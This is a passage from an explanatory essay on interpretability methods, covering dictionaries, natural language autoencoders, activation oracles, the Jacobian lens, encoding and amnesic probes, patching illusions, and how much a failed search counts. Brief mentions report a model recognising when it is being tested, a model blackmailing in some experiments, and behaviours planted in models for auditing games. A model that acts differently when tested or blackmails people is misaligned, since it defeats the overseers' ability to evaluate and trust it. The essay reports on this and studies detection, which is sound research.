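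As the dictionaries grew, the rest of the error in the middle layers stayed about the same size, so it may be something that more entries can't capture. A new dictionary trained on this part left 59 per cent of it unexplained, while one trained on the predictable part left 54 per cent unexplained. The first dictionary's features were also about five percentage points less interpretable. Engels and colleagues called this part nonlinear error. However, the encoder sets small entries to zero, so its own mistakes are also nonlinear functions of the activation, and the error is therefore not evidence of a nonlinear code like the one for "country" in BlueDot's network.

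They also found that large dictionaries do poorly on mostly the same tokens as small ones, so the errors are not just random misses that another training run would fix.

### Is any dictionary a full inventory?

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made a complete list of features look less likely, at least with present methods. Leask and colleagues (2025) added features from a large dictionary to a smaller one that had no close match for them. The error fell by about 10 per cent, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. The features of larger dictionaries can also be broken down further. When Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, it explained 55 per cent of their variance using about four components for each direction. A feature for "angry film review", for example, might break down into anger, film and review.

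Repeating the training with a different random start gives a mostly similar dictionary. Leask and colleagues found in one comparison that 94 per cent of the features had a fairly close match in the second run. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that recurring features carry most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns, but together they lie in a subspace that reappears across runs, so the runs may have found the same information and divided it into different features.

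Curved representations are even harder to find from a list of single directions. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) examined five types of dictionary on Llama-3.1-8B, using concepts such as years, colours and temperatures. The dictionaries had many features that each responded to part of a curve, rather than a few that together spanned it. For years, some features responded to a decade and others to the final digit. A researcher who read the labels one by one would see separate detectors and could miss the curve.

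Shi and colleagues also review comparisons between dictionary features and ordinary probes. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect, supervised methods detect it better on average than dictionary features do, even with scarce or mislabelled data. The reason to use dictionaries is therefore that they may find concepts nobody thought to specify, but Shi and colleagues note that these comparisons didn't measure that benefit.

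### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. They start with two copies of the language model under study:

- The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description. The researchers insert the activation into a fixed prompt in place of one token's embedding, and the model continues the text from there.
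- The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an activation. It keeps just the layers up to the one that the activation came from, followed by a learned linear step.

If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the squared error

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²].

The fraction of variance explained is 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²], where h̄ is the mean activation. For example, if the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and their mean, and 0.15 between activations and their reconstructions, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

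Training from scratch didn't work, because the verbalizer had never received an activation from a middle layer as input and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the last activation, and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe the features of the text that a language model would need to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. This gave a fraction of variance explained of about 0.3 to 0.4.

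Reinforcement learning then raised the fraction to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer can't, because the error can't pass back through written text. Instead, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial way of writing. For Gemma-3-27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised the fraction from 0.38 to 0.71.

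The squared error doesn't require the description to be readable or true. The two models could develop a private code. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. The verbalizer could also copy the original text, which completely determines the activation but doesn't show what information the model extracted from it. It sometimes quotes the text, but it can't copy everything because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer.

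The method also depends partly on human expectations. Claude's summaries determined the kinds of things the first descriptions mentioned, and their style persisted through later training. Attributes that no one would think to include in such a summary may be harder for the verbalizer to learn to express, and some information may be impossible to express well in words.

### The replies in Russian

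Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user in distress wrote in English, mentioned vodka, and got a reply in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have triggered the switch, because the descriptions of the activations included references to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

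Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively. In each, the descriptions referred to the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to represent the user as really being a speaker of that language. This suggested that someone might have translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the replies untranslated. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs.

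A linear probe for the user's native language might have detected the same attribute, but only if someone had thought to train one. The descriptions suggested the attribute without anyone asking about it, and the training data then provided evidence that didn't depend on the descriptions being accurate. Retraining the model without the faulty pairs would be a stronger test of whether they caused the behaviour.

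### Invented details

The descriptions also contain many false claims. One description for a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Another, for a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and checking those themes with other methods.

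Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a Claude model compare individual claims in the descriptions with the original texts, and found several signs that a claim is true. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description worsened reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to judge individual claims by. During reinforcement learning, the fraction of variance explained went up while the rate of false claims stayed about the same, so a higher fraction doesn't mean that a given claim is more likely to be true.

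These checks work for claims about the text. Claims about the model's own assessment, such as that it suspects it is being tested, are harder to check. Anthropic reports descriptions of this suspicion for 26 per cent of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark, and for less than 1 per cent of real conversations. To test whether the descriptions reflect actual suspicion, the researchers made the prompts of eleven tests more realistic, which should reduce it. The rate of such descriptions fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the differences were within the noise. The rate also rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and fell when they steered it away.

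These results support the direction of the changes but not the percentages. The researchers counted a conversation if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens had such a description, so checking more tokens would have given a higher rate. On one test, suspicion appeared in the model's written replies more often than in the descriptions, because the passage expressing it was short and the sample usually missed it.

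Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. After the model read the first line of the carrot couplet in its prompt, the description suggested that it was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The team edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", but the intervention succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

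### Asking questions

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "Is the user angry with the company or with the employee?" In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models and tested them on situations far from their training data. In one test, a model had learned to play a game in which it gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle correctly identified the aim of the game and the word, "tree".

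Researchers need questions with known answers to train an oracle. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training mixture combines a question-and-answer dataset, yes/no classification tasks, and predicting the tokens before or after the activation. Only the token prediction task needs no labels. Karvonen and colleagues found that more varied training data consistently improved the results, so oracles can generalise beyond the questions they have seen. But the user still has to think of the question, and nobody would have had much reason to ask whether the model represented an English-speaking user as Russian.

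An oracle's answer can also be influenced by the question. If asked whether a user is Russian, it might answer yes because the question makes that plausible. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, small changes of wording moved the scores by up to ten per cent in either direction. They also found invented claims harder to recognise in answers to questions than in unprompted descriptions. Their training recipe was very simple, so better oracles may be more stable.

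Even a correct answer may not reveal anything about how the model understood the text, because an oracle could reconstruct the nearby words from the activation and then work out the answer itself by reading them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* gives this as a reason the method is hard to evaluate. An unlimited probe has the same problem, and so, to some extent, do natural language autoencoders, since the verbalizer is also a full language model.

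### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens gives a list of words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate it from the model itself, without training a second model. A small change to an activation in layer ℓ at token t changes the final-layer activations at that token and later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes these changes. The researchers average it over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

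J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation h, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual output step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens described earlier is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves h unchanged. Averaging over many prompts is meant to find which tokens an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, rather than its effect in one sentence.

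In one example, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top word in several layers was "orange", although the output contained nothing about fruit. No one had trained a probe for oranges, and reading the activation took one matrix multiplication per layer. The lens therefore needs far less computation than a natural language autoencoder, which writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, and it leaves much less room for fabrication.

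However, its vocabulary is narrower, because the basic lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection". The lens also doesn't show how the words relate. For our film review, a list with "admiration", "anger", "acting" and "ending" wouldn't tell us which feeling was about the acting and which was about the ending. In the first third of the layers, the words make little sense, and the researchers don't know whether this is due to the model or a failure of the lens. Since the method looks for things that the model is disposed to say, it isn't suited to finding information that affects the output in other ways.

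### Predicting the activations

Another approach is to predict the activations from a list of attributes that researchers already know, then measure how much of the variation in the activations the prediction fails to recover. This share is the unexplained variance, 1 − R². Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) call this method an encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability*. It reverses an ordinary probe, which predicts an attribute from the activations.

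Shen and colleagues applied the method to models of speech and text. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, each at its best layer. These scores measure only how well a probe can tell the classes apart, and the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes, so the higher score for speakers does not show that the model represents speakers more prominently than sounds.

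The researchers therefore predicted the activations from the speaker, the speech sound, acoustic measurements such as pitch, and features of the words and grammar. They then left out one of these groups at a time and refitted the probe. The increase in unexplained variance measures what the omitted group contributes beyond the others. This increase was larger for the speech sounds and for the acoustic measurements than for the speaker, so the speaker contributed less to the activations even though it had the higher decoding score.

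The contrast was even greater in a version of the model they had trained further to recognise speakers. In its top layers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds fairly well, but leaving the sounds out of the encoding probe made almost no difference. As in Lampinen and colleagues' small networks, a probe can read an attribute that accounts for very little of the variance.

We could use an encoding probe on sentiment in the same way. If valence, arousal, the target of the feeling and the person who has it left half of the variance unexplained, that half would contain whatever the list leaves out, along with anything on the list that we had described badly. For example, suppose a model places the days of the week evenly around a circle, and we give the encoding probe the day as a number from 1 to 7. A linear prediction recovers only a third of the variance, even though the number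 identifies the day exactly. With a separate yes/no variable for each day, it recovers all of the variance.

Shen and colleagues found that the form of the description mattered in their data too. They described each word with a list of 100 numbers, and when they compressed these lists to 25 numbers, the words' contribution fell on average to about 57 per cent of what it had been. They therefore advise caution when comparing different kinds of attribute, and rely on what changes when they leave a group out rather than on the total left unexplained.

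### What does an unexplained remainder mean?

All of these methods leave a remainder, but researchers can't infer from its size how much they have missed, because the remainder could be several other things. For example, a natural language autoencoder that explains 0.7 of the variance doesn't necessarily miss 30 per cent of what the model represents.

What a dictionary leaves unexplained could be close to noise, in that no short description would capture it. Activations reflect every detail of the preceding text, and some of that variation may have no simple structure. Gao and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, trained dictionaries on random numbers for comparison. According to their fitted curves, doubling a dictionary's size reduces the part of the error that shrinks with size by about 16 per cent for GPT-2 activations, but by only 3 per cent for random numbers. If activations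 contain a similarly unstructured component, even very large dictionaries would leave most of it unexplained.

A poor fit can also leave a remainder when the list is complete, as with the days of the week. In sparse autoencoders, some versions of the penalty make the active entries too small, so the reconstruction leaves a remainder even when all the directions are right.

The remainder may also be variation that the model hardly uses. Braun and colleagues examined the highest-variance direction at one place in a language model and found that changing it after the first token had no effect on the output. An ordinary dictionary still used 593 entries to represent it, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

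However, we can't dismiss the whole remainder as noise. When Engels and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text less well. Adding back either the linearly predictable part of the error or the rest improved the predictions roughly in proportion to the size of the part added. So the model used information in both parts, including the one that the researchers couldn't explain as missing directions.

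A part of an activation that contains little of its variance can still strongly affect the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activation after prompts such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a part that they could rebuild from 16 directions of the Jacobian lens, which typically contained 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the smaller part with that of another sport, the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they replaced the larger part instead, with the change scaled to the same size, this happened in 5 per cent of trials.

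This test favours the small part, because the researchers built the lens from effects on the words the model outputs and then measured which word it output. The large part may matter more for other things, such as grammar. Even so, the parts of the activations that the lens captures accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance, so a method that explained 80 per cent could in principle miss everything the lens captures.

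A remainder is evidence for a particular attribute if it can be used to predict that attribute in new texts. For the film review, we could subtract everything that valence, arousal and the individual words predict about the activations, then train a probe on the rest to tell whether the anger is at the acting or the ending. If the probe succeeded, the activations would contain something missing from the original list. This method still needs labels. Without them, researchers can train a new dictionary on the remainder and try to interpret its features, as Engels and colleagues did for the two parts of their error. The new dictionaries explained less than half of the variance in each part (41 and 46 per cent).

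## Does the network use what was found, and does it need anything else?

Suppose researchers have found a direction, a plane or a dictionary entry that tracks valence. They can test whether the network uses it by removing it and checking whether the network's behaviour gets worse, which is a test of necessity. Testing directly whether the network also needs another representation requires a test of sufficiency, in which they keep what they found, replace the rest of the activations with baseline values, and check whether the behaviour is preserved.

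A representation can pass one test and fail the other. To continue "The actors were" after our film review, a model must represent both the feelings in the review and their targets. Removing valence would ruin the continuation, but valence alone isn't enough. If a model holds two copies of a review's valence and can classify the review from either, each copy is sufficient, but neither is necessary.

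### Causal completeness

Li and colleagues express sufficiency as an equation. Let z be the activations at some layer, g(z) the value of the representation, and f(z) the output that the rest of the network computes from z. The representation is causally complete if some function φ satisfies

f(z) = φ(g(z)).

Any two activations with the same value of the representation then give the same output. The weaker version replaces f(z) with one aspect of the output. In real networks the equation can hold only approximately. Li and colleagues think many networks combine such a representation with other rules of thumb.

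The equation is too easy to satisfy if z ranges only over activations from real texts. An unused copy of valence always has the same value as the copy the network uses, so it predicts the output equally well. Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing the equation on altered activations too.

Every route from the input to the output must also pass through the activations in z. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call such a set of activations a cut. The activations of all the tokens at one layer usually form a cut, but those of a single token don't, because later attention heads can read the other tokens. In one example, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at an early layer of a small Qwen model moves the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer.

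For a direction d of length one, the simplest sufficiency test replaces each activation h with m + ((h − m) · d) d, where m is the average activation. This keeps the activation's position along d and sets everything else to its average. Engels and colleagues did something similar for the circle of weekdays. But the resulting activations may be unlike any the network has processed, so it could fail for that reason rather than because it needs another representation of the attribute.

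A gentler test patches the position along d from the first text into a second real text, so that everything else comes from the second. If d is complete for the behaviour and the patch covers a cut, the output should match the first text's.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed a systematic test of necessity in *Amnesic Probing*. They used INLP to remove a grammatical attribute from BERT's final activations, stopping when a linear probe did at most one point better than always guessing the most common class. They then passed the edited activations to the step that predicts words. If that step relies on the attribute, its predictions should get worse.

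Any large edit can do damage, so as a control they also removed the same number of random directions. A second control checked whether INLP had removed other attributes too. They gave the model the correct labels for the missing attribute and retrained the output step. If its accuracy recovers, the loss of that attribute is enough to explain the damage.

Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 per cent of the words correctly, since in this version of the experiment it could see the word it had to predict:

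| Attribute | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
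| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe was 85 per cent accurate at detecting whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six attributes, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing an attribute harmed predictions, although six is a small sample.

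Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. Their results give this some support. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries from the final activations lowered its score by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Removing the ends of phrases did the most damage at layer 6. So the table shows that BERT's output step doesn't need an easily decoded attribute when the word is visible, but BERT may still use that attribute in earlier layers or when the word is hidden.

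The row for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations left the model hardly able to predict anything. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three attributes, and the random removals did more damage than INLP for two of them.

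They then removed grammatical relations with LEACE and with a method that removes one mean-difference direction for each class. BERT still predicted 86.8 and 79.5 per cent of the words, respectively, compared with about 94 per cent after they removed equally many random directions. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers its accuracy by 7 to 15 points rather than 87. Giving the labels back fully restored accuracy with these two methods, but not with INLP.

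### Removing too little

*Refit the Probe* criticises the more common practice of removing only the probe's own direction. The study trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, removed the direction, and trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

Suppose an activation holds an attribute y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Removing that number ruins the network's answers if the network also reads it, but leaves them unchanged if the network reads the second. In both cases, a new probe can recover y from the second number. The ablation therefore shows whether the network relies on the first copy, but not whether it needs the attribute.

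When the researchers used INLP to remove the attribute from two pretrained models, the models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy. Removing random subspaces of the same size took away less than 3 per cent of it. Representations that had looked unimportant under the smaller ablation now seemed essential. However, INLP can also remove related attributes, and random subspaces are a poor control for that.

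The same problem arises with single neurons. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a neuron that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating it changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of log loss, because many other neurons made the same distinction. The paper recommends ablating the corresponding direction instead, which affects all of these neurons at once. But a direction can also have a duplicate, as the (y, y) example shows.

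### Backup components and collateral damage

Some components become active only when others fail. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites McGrath and colleagues, who found that this backup behaviour can hide a component's importance in large language models. GPT-2 small has backup versions of the attention heads that copy names to the output.

Suppose one head normally adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a backup head adds 0.2. After researchers remove the main head, the backup's contribution rises to 2.5. The total falls only from 3.2 to 2.5, so the main head appears to contribute 0.7. Holding the backup at its original activation during the test would reveal the full 3. The small drop correctly shows that the network can work without the main head, but it understates what that head normally contributes.

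Later layers can also restore an attribute that was removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers still came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. INLP only stops linear probes from reading an attribute, so the later layers may have rebuilt it from information those probes couldn't use.

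Removing an attribute can also exaggerate its importance, because the removal can damage other attributes. According to *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), if the directions of two attributes have cosine similarity ρ, removing one direction leaves 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length. If valence and arousal had a similarity of 0.6, removing valence would leave 64 per cent of arousal's squared length. At 0.9, it would leave 19 per cent, and a drop in performance might result more from the damage to arousal than from the loss of valence.

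An oblique projection can remove one of the two directions and leave the other intact, as LEACE did for the two numbers in Jin and colleagues' example. But any linear edit that does this must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the similarity between the two directions. This minimum is 1.25 when ρ is 0.6 and 2.3 when ρ is 0.9, so the edit may disturb everything else more when the directions are more similar.

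### Dormant pathways

A successful patch doesn't prove that the network normally uses the patched direction. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the input to the output, because the first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

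Patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the whole input had changed. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and writes part of it into the second, which activates a pathway that is dormant in every normal run.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to supply the last word of sentences in which Mary and John go shopping together and John then hands a drink to Mary. To choose "Mary", it uses information about which of the two names came first. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for this order inside the MLP of layer 8 (a small feed-forward network that forms part of the layer) and another in the full activation after that layer. The table shows how far each patch reduced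 the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Full activation after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part has no effect on the MLP's output or, for the full activation, no direct effect on the three heads that copy the name. Inside the MLP, most of the effect depends on this part, and patching the entire MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction creates an illusion, while the direction in the full activation is genuine.

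In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test also rejects directions that everyone accepts. In the copying network, the third unit carries the signal, but its direction (0, 0, 1) has a component that the output weights map to zero. Removing that component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this new direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

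This result depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as in the GPT-2 experiments, gives the full 5. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when its remainder is rescaled, because the output depends on only one direction and both remainders lie along it. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in the copying network, with or without rescaling. This doesn't settle the GPT-2 case, where the output depends on hundreds of dimensions and the two directions gave very different results.

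Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they count as finding nothing. However, the model's preference for an answer can fall by almost half without the answer changing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of this size still matters because three such components together would change the answer. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not work for any other facts.

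The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues' own DAS directions changed 70 per cent of answers in the full activation and 4 per cent in the MLP. The groups disagree about whether to call the MLP direction an "illusion" or simply a fact about the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out. They think this unlikely, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. That seems a strong reason not to treat the direction as something the network learned.

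### When a part does more than the whole

DAS can exaggerate a direction's effect even where the network does use the information. Tigges and colleagues' sentiment direction scored 109.8 per cent on the film template, although patching the whole activation would score exactly 100. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain that if researchers split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

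Suppose the output is 3x − 2y, and both x and y rise by 1 when a review changes from negative to positive. Patching both raises the output by 1. Patching x alone raises it by 3, and patching y alone lowers it by 2. A search for the largest effect will find something close to x, although x represents sentiment no better than y.

The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger effects without limit. On the film template, DAS found directions in the last activation of six small models whose effects were 2.0 to 4.8 times that of changing the whole input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. By that standard, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has an inflated effect, at 140.7 per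 cent compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole-activation patch.

A sufficient direction should have the same effect as the whole activation, so a score well above 100 per cent is evidence against sufficiency. It means the rest of the activation also affects the output.

### When does information count as a representation?

Philosophers have proposed standards for calling an internal state a representation, and these require more than a successful probe. In 2023 Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a component of a language model represents a property. The component must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to do its task, and the component must be able to misrepresent the property. Researchers could test the last criterion by giving the component a wrong value and checking whether the model behaves as if that value were true.

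Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein later proposed four criteria for saying that a language model represents something as true, in the way a belief does. The representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. If a model represents "Paris is in France" as true, coherence would require it to represent "Paris is not in France" as false. A truth direction that worked for geography but not for chemistry would not be uniform.

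Phrase boundaries in BERT's final activations meet Harding's first criterion, since a probe can read them. When BERT can see the word it is predicting, there is no sign that they meet the second. They would probably fail the third too, because giving the output step false phrase boundaries shouldn't change its predictions if it ignores phrase boundaries. By these standards, the final activations contain information about phrase boundaries but don't represent them for the purpose of predicting visible words. An earlier layer might still represent them.

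Both proposals count information as a representation only if the network uses it. If a new probe reads the target of the anger in our film review, it has found more information. Before calling that information another representation, Harding would also want evidence that the model relies on it, for example when it describes the actors.

### Enough for which behaviour?

A representation can be complete for one behaviour and incomplete for another. For example, Nadia might open a letter from her landlord and be furious in one version of a story and terrified in another. A valence direction gives both versions the same strongly negative reading. That reading may be enough if the model only has to label the story as positive or negative. If so, researchers could swap everything else between the two versions without changing the label.

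If the model has to continue the story, the furious Nadia might ring the landlord and shout, while the terrified one might hide the letter. Valence is the same in both cases, so no function of it can predict which she does, even though the valence direction was enough for the label. The emotion vectors in Claude show the same limit, since "happy" and "sad" have opposite valence but both reduced blackmail.

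Completeness also depends on the inputs. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define a task as a subset of the possible inputs. They hold that an explanation of how a model does a task should stay the same when researchers alter components that play no causal part in that task. A component irrelevant to one set of inputs may be essential to another. Li and colleagues call a representation "local" if it explains the output only on some inputs, and suspect that general-purpose models contain only local representations.

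Even film reviews may be too broad a set, since Tigges and colleagues' sentiment direction had much less effect on real reviews than on their template. To find what else matters, researchers can compare texts that have the same valence reading but different behaviour. In the Nadia example, the texts differ in whether the emotion is anger or fear, so researchers can probe for that next.

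## What does a failed search show?

Researchers who have accounted for valence can then look for anger, fear or something less familiar, and sometimes they will find nothing. A failed search is good evidence that a representation is absent only if the search would probably have found it if it were there.

### The search for a persistent emotion

The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to whichever emotion matters for the current words. Suppose a character is desperate about medical bills but spends the next ten minutes discussing a printer. Sofroniew and colleagues wanted to know whether the model still represents the desperation along a direction that a probe could read at every token of the character's speech.

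They generated dialogues that each begin with a description of a character's emotion. Five conditions varied how that emotion relates to what the character then says. The researchers pooled the dialogues and trained one logistic regression to tell which of 15 emotions the character had, using activations from the character's turns. They held back 10 per cent of the data for testing:

| Condition | Accuracy |
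|---|---|
| Emotion expressed naturally | 71.3% |
| Emotion hidden | 76.0% |
| Emotion unexpressed, neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Emotion unexpressed, character writes a story | 76.0% |
| Emotion unexpressed, character discusses other people | 82.6% |

Guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time, so the search appeared to have succeeded. The probe even identified hidden emotions slightly more often than openly expressed ones.

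Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the probe on a large collection of natural documents and read the passages where it was most active. A probe for lasting emotions should pick out passages about people who have them, but the passages they read contained little recognisable emotion. The probe's activations were also very low across the collection. The researchers therefore suspected that the probe had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues, and they did not count it as evidence of a persistent state.

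The held-out test could not have exposed this problem, because the test dialogues would have had the same peculiarities. For example, a model writing lines for a grieving character might choose slightly different words even when the topic is gardening, but those word choices would not indicate grief in a newspaper article. The lower accuracy on neutral topics, only about half that in the other conditions, also fits this explanation, since a state present at every token should be about as easy to read there as elsewhere.

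Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that if the model has a persistent state for each character, it probably stores the state nonlinearly or in the keys and values that attention uses. If it uses keys and values, the information about the medical bills would stay at the tokens that mention them. The activations would contain no trace of desperation during the conversation about the printer, but when a colleague asks whether Cameron is all right, a query would match the earlier keys and bring the desperation back. This would let the model keep track of the emotion without keeping it active, which fits the researchers' other finding that the vector for a person's emotion becomes active again when the text returns to that person.

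This probe could also have missed an existing linear direction if quirks of wording separated the training dialogues better than the persistent state did. The less often such a search finds a direction that exists, the more seriously we should take this possibility.

### How much should a null result count?

Suppose that before a search, we think a representation is as likely to exist as not. Suppose also that the method reports a representation 60 per cent of the time when one exists and 5 per cent of the time when none exists. These figures are invented for illustration.

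Imagine 200 such searches, 100 with a representation to find and 100 without. The method misses 40 of the representations and correctly reports nothing in 95 of the searches without one. The representation therefore exists in 40 of the 135 null results, so a null result lowers the probability that it exists from 50 to about 30 per cent. If the method found 95 per cent of the representations, only 5 of 100 null results would be misses, and a null result would lower the probability to 5 per cent.

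In general, if p is the probability before the search, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms, then

P(present | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The next table keeps false alarms at 5 per cent and varies the other assumptions:

| Detection rate | One null, starting from 50% | One null, starting from 90% | Two independent nulls, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
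| 15% | 47% | 89% | 44% |
| 60% | 30% | 79% | 15% |
| 95% | 5% | 32% | 0.3% |

The last column applies only if the two searches fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose the method misses 40 per cent of representations because no linear probe can read them. Another linear probe would then miss the same ones, and the probability would stay at 30 per cent however often researchers repeated the search. A different kind of method would be more informative, even if its detection rate were no better.

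The calculation also helps explain why Sofroniew and colleagues were right to distrust their high accuracies. With the original figures, a positive result would raise the probability from 50 to 92 per cent. But if generated dialogues caused false alarms half of the time, a positive result would raise it to only 55 per cent. Checking the probe on natural documents could catch these errors.

### Measuring the detection rate

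Researchers estimate detection rates using positive controls, which are tests on something they know to be present. They plant a representation or behaviour in a model, give the model to investigators who don't know what it is, and count how often the investigators find it. To estimate the false alarm rate, they also need to test models without the planted item.

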